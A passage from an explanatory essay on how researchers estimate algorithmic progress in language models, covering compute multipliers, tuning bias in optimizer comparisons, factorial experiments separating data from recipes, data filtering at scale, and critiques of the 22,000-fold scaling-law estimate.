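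The gains shrink considerably as the model grows. Sanderson and colleagues class LayerNorm, rotary encodings and FlashAttention as "compute-independent" because they help, or at least do no harm, at both scales. But the joint multiplier falls from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubles in size. An analyst who applied the smaller model's multiplier to the larger one would overstate the gain by almost a factor of two.

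Sanderson and colleagues class multi-query and sparse attention as "compute-dependent" because both hurt the smaller model and come close to breaking even in the larger one. The larger-model figures are hard to accept as they stand. Sparse attention reached a lowest loss of 3.418 there, clearly better than the plain model's 3.542. Under the stated method, a variant that beats the target within its 50,000 steps should have a multiplier of at least 1, but the reported figure is 0.96. The multi-query figure has the same problem, since that variant reached a loss of 3.535. In the smaller model, neither variant matched the plain model's final loss, so they compared compute at each variant's own lowest loss instead.

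FlashAttention also shows that a compute multiplier measured in FLOP leaves out gains in training speed. It cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, with essentially no change in the FLOP count needed to reach the target. A developer paying for chips by the hour would value that speedup.

The choice of components limits how far either set of experiments generalizes to progress as a whole. Josephson, one of the researchers on the nanoGPT project, explains that the team picked techniques that kept reappearing across families of models, because those seemed more likely to be real improvements. The techniques also had to be feasible to build, which ruled out mixture-of-experts. The multipliers therefore describe a few ideas that lasted rather than a typical sample of what researchers try.

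### How poor tuning inflates a multiplier

Tuning can distort all of these results. If the old version of a component has a poor learning rate, it needs extra compute to reach the target loss, and the new version gets the credit. The error can be large because loss falls so slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give the approximation

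relative change in compute ≈ (relative change in loss) / α

where α is the exponent that relates loss to compute. With α = 0.05, at the low end of published estimates, a 2% difference in loss is equivalent to a 40% difference in compute. A tuning mistake that barely shows on a loss curve can thus be bigger than the gain from SwiGLU.

Optimizers provide the clearest evidence that a weak baseline can exaggerate the gain from changing one component. Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, often claiming that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) traced much of this claimed advantage to poorly tuned AdamW baselines. For models of about 100 million parameters, many papers had copied GPT-3's AdamW settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to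 twice as fast, so a new optimizer could appear to double training speed without being any better than a properly tuned AdamW.

Using identical settings for two optimizers does not make the comparison fair, because their best settings can differ. The best weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, including learning rate, batch size and numerical precision. It recommends a comparable tuning budget for each optimizer, since a new method can look worse than it is when run with AdamW's settings.

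Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, and tuned each one separately. They started with settings close to the published ones, changed one setting at a time, and kept a change only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change met that threshold. For AdamW on a 130-million-parameter model, a longer warmup (the initial period when the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch reduced the loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

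Full searches take too much compute for large models, so they next identified the settings whose best values change with scale. AdamW had four such settings, while Muon, one of the strongest newer optimizers, had only one, the learning rate. They retuned only these settings on mid-sized models and fitted formulas to predict the best values at 1.2 billion parameters. To check the predictions, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found.

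*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* measures each optimizer's speedup over AdamW in training tokens. For each model size, it fits a curve to AdamW's loss as the amount of data grows, estimates how many tokens AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's loss, and divides that by the number the new optimizer used. With fair tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of each parameter separately. Their speedup fell from 1.3 or 1.4 times at the smallest size to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

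A 1.1-fold advantage in tokens may bring very little benefit. These optimizers do more arithmetic per step, and Wen and colleagues put the overhead at up to 10% in a good implementation, which could cancel most of the gain. At 1.2 billion parameters and the longest training runs, the Muon model averaged 66.98% on a set of benchmarks, slightly below the AdamW model's 67.15%.

Results also depend on when researchers measure the loss. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross more than once as this happens. They recommend comparing only finished runs. The nanoGPT multipliers do not meet that standard, because they come from comparing the plain model's last step with an earlier step of the improved model. If the learning rate fell over the run, the plain model had the full benefit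 of the decay and the improved model did not, which would make the reported multipliers too low.

### When careful studies disagree

Carefully tuned studies still disagree about how good the new optimizers are. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which also compared eleven methods with extensive tuning, ranked AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the difference. The other study did its most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while theirs used batches of at least 400,000. Small batches make each update noisier, and AdEMAMix and Mars are designed to average out noise. Wen and colleagues chose large batches partly because they trained on many chips, which need large batches to stay busy.

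Qiu and colleagues dispute that the new optimizers' advantage shrinks in larger models. They suspected that the optimizers fell behind because their settings had not been scaled properly. They derived rules for changing the learning rate as a network gets wider or deeper, and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and the related optimizer Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the scaling was incorrect.

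*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the researchers behind the 1.1 figure, also recovered part of the lost gain. It replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. Muon then beat AdamW by 20–30% at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% under ordinary weight decay. Muon's multiplier thus depends on another part of the recipe, which an ablation that always used weight decay would not have shown.

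Uneven tuning could also explain some of the gap in the Retro experiment, even if mismatched components played no part. Gundlach and colleagues tried at least three learning rates for each single reversion. For the scaling fits, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model widths for each of the modern Transformer, the Retro version and the LSTM. If the single reversions were less well tuned, their multipliers would be too high, and so would the product. Rerunning the single reversions with the wider search would help separate the two explanations.

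Older designs are at a further disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers well and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered "golden" hyperparameters could shrink the gaps they measured. In one of their checks, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and 5.9 without it. An established LSTM recipe used dropout, so following it would have exaggerated the Transformer's advantage.

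The right settings for an LSTM in a comparison with a Transformer depend on the purpose of the comparison. To find out what the Transformer design contributes, researchers should give the LSTM the best settings they can find today. To explain how much practice has improved since the LSTM era, they may want the settings people used then, because learning to choose better ones is also algorithmic progress. In that case, they need to count the gain from better settings separately. Otherwise the new architecture or optimizer gets credit for what researchers learned about tuning the old one.

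## Crossing old and new inputs in a full grid

An ablation measures a component's effect in one system, and that effect may differ in another. A full grid, which statisticians call a full factorial design, covers every combination of old and new inputs, so researchers can measure interactions instead of assuming there are none. The eight invented test scores formed a full grid for three inputs. Real grids are rare for language models because every cell needs at least one training run.

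### Old and new solvers on old and new computers

The smallest grid has two inputs, each in an old and a new version. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran one in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* to compare progress in algorithms with progress in hardware over two decades. A SAT solver is a program that tries to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Researchers have used the same file format for these formulas since the 1990s, so old solvers can still read newer problems.

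They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new computer alone adds 27 problems and the new solvers alone add 41, but together they add 138. The interaction between them accounts for the other 70, about half of the total gain.

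Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, because new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems, while old solvers on the new computer solved 80. The ranking is the same starting from the new system, where going back to the old solvers loses 111 problems and going back to the old computer loses 97, again a difference of 14. With only two inputs, the two differences always match because both equal the gap between the two mixed cells. Hardware's share of the gain is much less stable, at 20% if hardware is upgraded first and 70% if it is upgraded last.

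The size of the interaction also depends on how the results are combined. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group solves it, the four cells become 87, 124, 124 and 198. Each upgrade alone adds 37 problems, and the interaction adds another 37, which is a third of the total gain instead of half.

Individual solvers also gained very different amounts from the new computer. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware, in which case the gains from algorithms and hardware would depend on each other.

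The choice of problems also matters, because a harder set would have left more room for a joint gain. The researchers wanted problems that old solvers had some chance of solving, and the new solvers on the new computer solved over 95% of them.

### Running half the grid

Five changes, each on or off, make 32 combinations. To save compute, researchers can run a balanced selection of them, called a fractional factorial design. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used this design to test five changes to a language model with about 51 million parameters. The experiment covered the 16 combinations with an odd number of changes switched on, with two runs of each. The two runs used different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the portion of training text.

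Averaged over the combinations, mixture-of-experts layers lowered the loss by 0.098 nats, the Muon optimizer by 0.051, a design that replaces most attention layers with a running memory by 0.037, and extra normalization by 0.019. The fifth change, a gate on the output of attention, made almost no difference on average. Adding the gate alone to the unmodified model lowered the loss by 0.019, so an ablation on that model would have made it look as useful as the extra normalization.

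The gains mostly combined, but six of the ten pairwise interactions exceeded Sengupta's margin for noise. Based on the reported averages, Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 nats in models with ordinary attention and 0.038 in models with the running memory.

Running only half the grid leaves some effects impossible to tell apart. In these 16 combinations, the interaction between Muon and the running memory always appears together with the three-way interaction of the other changes, so that calculation assumes the three-way interaction is small. Repeating the same runs wouldn't separate the two, but running the full grid would.

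Repeating runs helps distinguish interactions from chance. With one run per combination, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, and got a figure about six times too high. Only the three largest effects stood out then. The second set of runs showed that several smaller effects and interactions were also real.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

The experiment mentioned at the start, with model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, used a larger grid to separate the effects of data and algorithms. It took one public model recipe and one public corpus of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the architecture, optimizer, initial parameter values and learning-rate schedule. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

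The experimenters trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried different splits between model size and amount of training text, and chose the split with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. All runs used the same tokenizer, batch size and context length, which is the amount of text a model can read at once.

The experimenters compared models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. Comparing loss would have been unfair because the models were trained on different corpora, and a model tends to be best at predicting text like its own training text. They trained all 49 combinations in the 7 × 7 grid at a single compute budget of 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, with one seed each. The curves of score against compute use at least three seeds per point.

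The multiplier is the reference model's compute budget divided by the least compute at which the improved version's curve reaches the same score. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus had a multiplier of 12.0, so the newer corpus needed only about 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the same score. Changing the recipe had a multiplier of 3.7.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
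|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Product of the two (arithmetic) | 1.87 | 44 |
| Both together, measured | 1.57 | 15 (arithmetic) |

The experimenters divided data's multiplier of 12.0 by the recipes' 3.7 and reported 3.24 times more efficiency from data than from recipes. This ratio is a poor guide to shares, because multipliers of 120 and 37 would give the same ratio even though their logarithms are much closer in proportion. In base-ten logarithms, data contributed 1.08 and recipes 0.57, so data's gain was about 1.9 times as large.

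The two separate gains also overlap. Their product is about 44, but the joint gain of 1.57 a year compounds to only 15 over six years. The reported error ranges, which cover one standard deviation, don't easily explain the gap. Even the low ends of the separate yearly gains, 1.45 and 1.19, multiply to 26 over six years, more than the 20 from the high end of the joint gain, 1.65. The experimenters warn that the recipe multipliers are less certain than these ranges suggest, because they did little tuning.

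If we measure each gain separately from the 2019 recipe and the 2019 corpus, the new corpus cuts the compute needed from 10^19 to 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP. Adding the new recipe then cuts it to 6.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The new recipe reduces compute by a factor of 3.7 with the old corpus but only 1.25 with the new one. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain if the corpus changes first and 52% if it changes last. Data has the larger share in either order, but 52% would hardly support the claim that most progress came from data.

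The published account does not state which corpus the experimenters held fixed when comparing recipes, or which recipe when comparing corpora. If they used the 2025 versions, the 52% and 92% would roughly swap places. If they used versions from the middle of the period, the separate and joint gains don't belong to the same two-by-two grid, so the overlap can't be calculated from them. Multipliers can be multiplied together only when each is measured from the system that the previous change produced.

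### Why additive scores don't settle the question

The experimenters concluded that data and recipes were mostly independent. They fitted the 49 scores with the formula

score = overall mean + recipe effect + corpus effect

which has no interaction term, and it explained 88% of the variance. This seems hard to reconcile with separate gains that overstate the joint gain threefold, but both can be true.

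Interactions can be large even when an additive formula explains a high percentage of the variance. In the invented table of eight scores, interactions made up 26 of the 50 points between the oldest and newest models, yet the same kind of additive formula explains 91% of the variance in those scores. The fitted effect of each input is its average effect over all the combinations, so it absorbs much of the interaction. The unexplained 12% in the real grid is also hard to interpret, because with one seed per combination it mixes interaction with noise.

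Scores and compute multipliers are also on different scales. The table gives invented scores for four systems whose gains at 10^19 FLOP are perfectly additive. The multiplier is the factor by which each system can reduce its compute and still score 40.

| System | Score at 10^19 FLOP | Points per tenfold increase in compute | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old data | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| New recipe, old data | 42 | 4 | 3.2 |
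| Old recipe, new data | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| New recipe, new data | 47 | 7 | 10 |

The new recipe adds 2 points and the new data adds 5, whichever is added first. The system with both is 7 points above the target and loses 7 points for every tenfold cut in compute, so its multiplier is 10. Multiplying the separate multipliers for the recipe and the data gives 32. If all four systems had gained 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the multipliers would have been 2.5 for the recipe, 10 for the data and 25 for both, which is exactly the product of the first two.

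Even when scores are additive, therefore, the multipliers multiply together only if the curves are straight and parallel on a logarithmic compute scale. The 88% figure comes from one budget, so it cannot show whether they are. Training the four corner combinations of the grid at every budget would show this.

### How far the split between data and recipes extends

The choice of benchmark affects both multipliers. The Pile, a corpus that includes patents, legal opinions, scientific papers and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The experimenters suggest that these sources help little with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. A test of coding or legal knowledge might rank the two corpora differently. GPT-NeoX, a later recipe than GPT-2, scored lower than GPT-2 at 10^19 FLOP despite its lower loss on held-out text. The multipliers for the Pile and GPT-NeoX also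 required extrapolation.

The experimenters mainly tuned the peak learning rate and chose one recipe and one corpus to represent each year. They note that other choices could have changed the multipliers considerably. Most of the corpora were selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the experiment did not cover synthetic text or examples written by paid experts.

The experiment also could not measure whether better recipes make larger training runs possible, which the experimenters consider the recipes' main benefit. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research on architectures and initialization aims to prevent this. A compute multiplier can't capture this benefit, because if the old recipe fails altogether at a large scale, no amount of compute for it exists to compare with the new recipe's.

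*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* makes a similar claim about leading models on weaker evidence, which Millidge calls "theoretically just vibes". His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model whose architecture and training setup he considers practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2. He attributes most of its much better performance to larger datasets that match the tested tasks more closely. To test the claim, he proposed training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on datasets from both years, using the same compute. The seven-by-seven grid closely resembles that experiment, and its results support his view. But he attributes the gain largely to synthetic text aimed at particular skills, while the grid measured the effect of selecting better web pages.

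In a forum discussion of Beren Millidge's essay, one reader noted that Gundlach and colleagues had identified algorithmic gains of 6,930×, out of the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated. If data accounts for the rest, it contributed a factor of about 3. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that the rest need not be data, and that the calculation concerns loss, not performance on practical tasks.

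The distinction matters because data affects how well a low loss carries over to other tasks. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plotted loss on general text against loss on test questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Changing the training corpus moved the curve substantially, while switching from a Transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture, hardly moved it. Two models trained on the same corpus to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on the tests, whatever their architecture. Architecture still matters, because a better one can reach a given loss with less compute. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also lacked a full grid. They could not afford to train every combination of corpus, architecture and tokenizer, so they changed one of the three at a time among models that matched on the other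 two.

Experiments that vary only the data are more common. *DataComp-LM* provides fixed training recipes for models from 412 million to 7 billion parameters, so researchers can compare ways of selecting text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. Its baseline experiments found that using a trained model to select good text was key. Such experiments cover a single row of the grid, so they can't show whether the gain depends on the recipe. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that it may, reporting that differences between well-tuned architectures can almost disappear in models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. It argues that stronger data makes comparisons between architectures more meaningful by letting models learn more skills for the same budget.

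### Filtering and scale

The multiplier of 12.0 might not hold for much larger models. The experimenters suggest that small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Larger ones can absorb lower-quality text and may gain more from having a lot of it.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this idea directly. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. They then trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times. As compute increased, the unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, it was still worse than four of the five filtered versions after 100 billion training tokens. For models with 330 million parameters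 or more, it eventually beat all five.

Filtering therefore helps at low compute and hurts at high compute, so no single estimate of its contribution applies at every budget. Some of the rejected text evidently contains useful information. Even documents with their words in random order improved the 330-million-parameter model after enough training, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

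The crossover moves to much higher compute when there is more text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, one of the filtered versions, after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues project that for the full 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would win at about 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP they cite for the largest pretraining runs. This is a long extrapolation, and they expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited. Their result suggests that the benefit of filtering will shrink with scale, but it doesn't show that it has already disappeared for leading models.

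Greater scale could also increase data's contribution. At 10^19 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a model trains on about 6 billion tokens, while OpenWebText contains about 9 billion. The models therefore never ran out of text, and the much larger size of later corpora could not have helped. A larger run would have to repeat OpenWebText many times, which would give the newer corpora an advantage that the grid didn't measure.

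Forecasters care about the split because data improvements may not continue in the same way. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought considers it plausible that a large fraction of measured algorithmic progress came from better data. It argues that filtering can only raise the quality of a corpus towards that of the best human work, after which developers would have to create better material from scratch. It expects this to slow progress but not stop it. In an Epoch AI essay, Ho observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than algorithms that need greater scale to be useful.

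## Estimating contributions from the record of past models

Full grids are far too expensive for leading models. For example, nobody has trained a 2014 language model with a 2023 compute budget. Researchers can estimate the missing results from published models. They fit a scaling law that includes the date, then put an old date and a new budget into the formula.

### A scaling law with a date in it

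Ho and colleagues started from the law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β and replaced the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D with "effective" versions that grow over time:

N_eff = N · exp(g_N(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · exp(g_D(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which models get better at using parameters and text. If g_D is 0.7, a model gets as much from its text as a model from the previous year would have got from twice that amount of text. Because compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

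The rates come from dividing one slope by another. In the published fit, the exponent on text is 0.030, so ten times as much text shrinks the data term by 6.7%. With the amount of text held fixed, the term's logarithm falls by 0.038 a year, which shrinks the term by 3.7%. Dividing 0.038 by 0.030 gives g_D = 1.27, so one year of progress is equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much text. The estimate for g_N is close to zero, so the required compute halves about every 6.6 months.

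The split between parameters and text is unreliable, since neither rate differs significantly from zero by itself. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, a higher rate for one usually came with a lower rate for the other, so the sum of the two rates is better determined than either rate alone.

To estimate what 2014 algorithms would have done with 2023 inputs, an analyst sets Y to 2014 and uses the N and D of a 2023 model. The formula can predict a loss for every combination of an old and a new model's values, and Ho and colleagues calculated Shapley values from such predictions. However, the interactions between the factors come from the shape of the formula, because nobody observed most of the combinations.

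### Fitting the formula to 231 models

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on three tests, two made from Wikipedia articles and the older Penn Treebank. The results were mostly perplexities, which are the exponential of the loss. About 231 of the models also had a known publication date, parameter count and dataset size. The main analysis used at most three models from any paper, which removed about 50 of these.

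They tried 15 versions of the formula, each with six strengths of a penalty on extreme parameter values, for 90 specifications in total. Some versions allowed progress only in the use of parameters or only in the use of text. Others gave each test its own constants or let the exponents change over time. They compared the specifications using leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the formula to all the models but one, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for every model.

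The preferred version has separate values of A and B for each test and sets E to zero, because E could not be estimated reliably from the data. It explained about 91% of the variance in the held-out results. Versions with changing exponents typically explained 88% to 91%, so the data barely distinguish progress that shifts the scaling curve from progress that changes its slope.

The definition of D matters more. The formula C = 6ND counts every token the model processes, but Ho and colleagues defined D as the size of the dataset, however many times the model went through it. When they instead counted every pass, assuming a single pass where a paper gave no number, they found no statistically significant improvement in efficiency. They distrust this result because some papers reported 100 to 1,000 passes, and repeated text helps less each time. Allowing for those diminishing returns brought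 the halving time back to 5.8 months.

### From a halving time to 22,000×

The preferred version gives a median halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Combining all the versions gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. This combined estimate is the basis for the headline result that required compute halves about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

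Those figures are from the later version of the paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference. The first version, from March 2024, gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Ho and colleagues then rechecked their data and corrected some errors. They also combined one specification from each version of the formula, rather than only the ten best specifications, which better reflected their uncertainty about which version was right.

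The 22,000× gain is an extrapolation based on a constant halving time of 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023. Nine years at that pace is 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Small changes in the halving time make a very large difference over nine years, as the table shows.

| Basis of the estimate | Halving time in months | Gain over nine years (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| All versions, fast end of the interval | 1.7 | about 10^19 |
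| Preferred version, median | 6.1 | 210,000 |
| All versions, median | 7.5 | 22,000 |
| Models matching Megatron-LM | 11.7 | 600 |
| Models matching ALiBi | 16.6 | 90 |
| All versions, slow end of the interval | 22.5 | 28 |

Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% of the growth in effective compute at the 7.5-month median and 19% at the slow end of the range.

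The Megatron-LM and ALiBi rows come from a more direct check. Ho and colleagues took each model's loss as a target and looked at how much compute later models used to reach a similar loss. They prefer the fitted formula because the result of this check depends on which target is chosen, and few later models come close enough to the target to be compared. Still, the rates of progress from both direct estimates are much slower than the headline rate.

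Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, anywhere in the dataset. Early researchers didn't train models on very large amounts of compute, so the record has no large, inefficient models to compare with small modern ones. Ho and colleagues warn that their results are not compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones if developers used every modern technique. Some techniques may help only at large scale.

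The same method can isolate a single innovation if the formula has a term for it. Ho and colleagues added a factor that multiplies the loss of every Transformer and found that the design typically lowers loss by 5.4%, equivalent to using 9.6 times more compute at a budget of 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain close to this, 5.9 to 7.9 times, for the step from LSTM to modern Transformer, although their experiments used far smaller models.

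### The earlier fit to image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu had developed the approach for image classification. They predicted accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, instead of loss. Their formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data. It uses training compute where the language formula uses model size, because compute gave a better fit.

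They had fewer models to work with, so they added priors, starting assumptions that pull each parameter towards zero unless the data provide enough evidence otherwise. Without priors, about 5% of their fits to resampled data gave unrealistic values for the effect of training data.

"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Almost all the progress came from better use of compute, with no discernible improvement in the use of data. The equivalent fit for language models attributes progress to better use of text instead, but this difference may mean little because that fit can barely distinguish better use of text from better use of parameters.

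### What "algorithms" includes

Both formulas use the date in place of a measure of algorithms. The estimated algorithmic progress is therefore a residual, the improvement that compute and data don't explain. It includes the effect of every omitted influence that changed over time, as did the economist Robert Solow's 1957 measure of technical change in the American economy.

Better training text is one such influence, and it can have a large effect on these tests. Ho and colleagues cite a reimplementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a dataset of fixed size lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.27 to 5.59. In their main results, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the better data lowered it as much as almost four years of such progress would. Part of the benefit presumably came from training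 on text that resembled the test.

Changes in how researchers evaluate models can also look like algorithmic progress. Undoing some formatting quirks in the Wikipedia test improved one model's perplexity by 10%, as much as a year of algorithmic progress. Splitting text into pieces smaller than words improved an older LSTM's perplexity by 30%. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that letting models read longer passages may have reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did, although they consider longer context partly an algorithmic achievement.

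They argue that most differences in evaluation are random or happened only once, and that changes in evaluation practice are unlikely to have produced a 10% improvement every year. Two further checks support them. The halving time was 5.5 months after adding a term for vocabulary size, and 5.7 months after refitting the formula only to models trained on a benchmark's training set but not its test set.

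### Compute and date rise together

Developers adopted better algorithms in the same years that they bought more compute. Suppose, with invented figures, that scores rise by 6 points a year while training compute grows tenfold a year. The extra compute might account for all 6 points. Or it might account for 2 and better algorithms for the other 4, in which case a year of algorithmic progress is worth a 100-fold increase in compute. If every model lies exactly on the trend, both explanations fit perfectly.

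Separating the effects of compute and algorithmic progress requires models that depart from the trend of rising compute, such as a recent model trained on little compute. The dataset of Ho and colleagues helps because it covers more than eight orders of magnitude of compute and includes many models away from the leading edge. They still list the correlation between compute and time as a limitation, and it is one reason their intervals are so wide. Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem, since two formulas can predict held-out models equally well while attributing different shares of the gains to compute and algorithms.

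### Developers choose their compute

Models off the trend help only if developers did not base their budgets on how good their algorithms were. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that they probably did. Developers can test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how large a run to pay for, so the published record is a selected sample of the possible combinations of algorithms and budgets.

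Whitfill simplifies the formula by ignoring E and the limits of model size. Taking logarithms then gives

ln L = ln B − βln D − βg(Y − Y₀) − βε

where g is the true yearly rate of progress and ε is how far a developer's algorithms are above or below the average for that year. Ho and colleagues' formula leaves out the last term, because it treats all developers in a given year as equally good. The omission is harmless if ε is unrelated to the amount of text.

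If developers with better algorithms also use more text, the fit credits text with some of what the algorithms did. Text then looks more powerful than it is, a year of progress looks equivalent to less text, and the fit underestimates progress. If developers with better algorithms use less text, the fit overestimates progress. Whitfill's result for large samples can be rearranged as

estimated g = (g − sh)/(1 + s)

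Here h is the yearly growth of ln D, and s is the average change in ε for each unit increase in ln D, after removing the common time trend. The formula assumes s is greater than −1. With invented rates of g = 0.45 and h = 0.6, the estimate is correct when s is 0, falls to 0.21 when s is 0.3, and rises to 0.90 when s is −0.3.

The correlation could plausibly be positive or negative. A company with strong data engineering may also have strong algorithms, but a company whose algorithms already give it the best product has less reason to pay for a bigger dataset. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between ε and ln D produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The exact estimates depend on how much algorithms are assumed to vary, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

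To estimate the actual bias, Whitfill compares two values of the exponent β. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give around 0.37, while the fit to published models gives around 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, Whitfill's "first-pass" estimate is that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate ninefold. Dividing it by nine would lengthen the halving time from 7.5 months to more than five years and reduce the 22,000× gain to about 3×. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of more than 3× from replacing the LSTM alone.

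Whitfill notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already suggested one. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes and are therefore hard to distinguish from the data.

Setting E to zero is another possible reason for the small exponents. In the law fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues, doubling Chinchilla's training text lowers its total loss by only about 1.5%, because most of that loss is E. Fitting a formula without E to this change would give an exponent of about 0.02, although the law's own exponent is 0.28. Leaving out E shrinks the measured effect of a year by the same proportion as the exponent, so their ratio, which determines the halving time, need not change. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because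 adding E hardly changed their exponents. But their fitted E for the main Wikipedia test was about zero, compared with 1.69 in Hoffmann's law, so their check doesn't rule out the explanation.

In Whitfill's simplified model, selection alone cannot explain a ninefold gap between the exponents, because the contributions must still add up to the observed yearly fall in loss. If β were really 0.37, dataset growth of about 12% a year would account for the entire fall in loss in the published fit. Datasets grew much faster, so algorithms would have had to get worse. Selection could still bias the estimate in either direction, but the gap between the exponents is a poor measure of the size of that bias.

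Whitfill suggests assigning compute or algorithms at random in experiments, or finding an event that changed developers' compute without affecting the quality of their algorithms. An unexpected delay in a chip delivery might qualify.

### Measuring the slope within model families

Comparing models of different sizes built with the same recipe is another way to separate the effect of compute from that of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses such families to estimate the effect of compute, then attributes the remaining improvement to algorithms. Instead of loss, it uses a capability score that covers many benchmarks.

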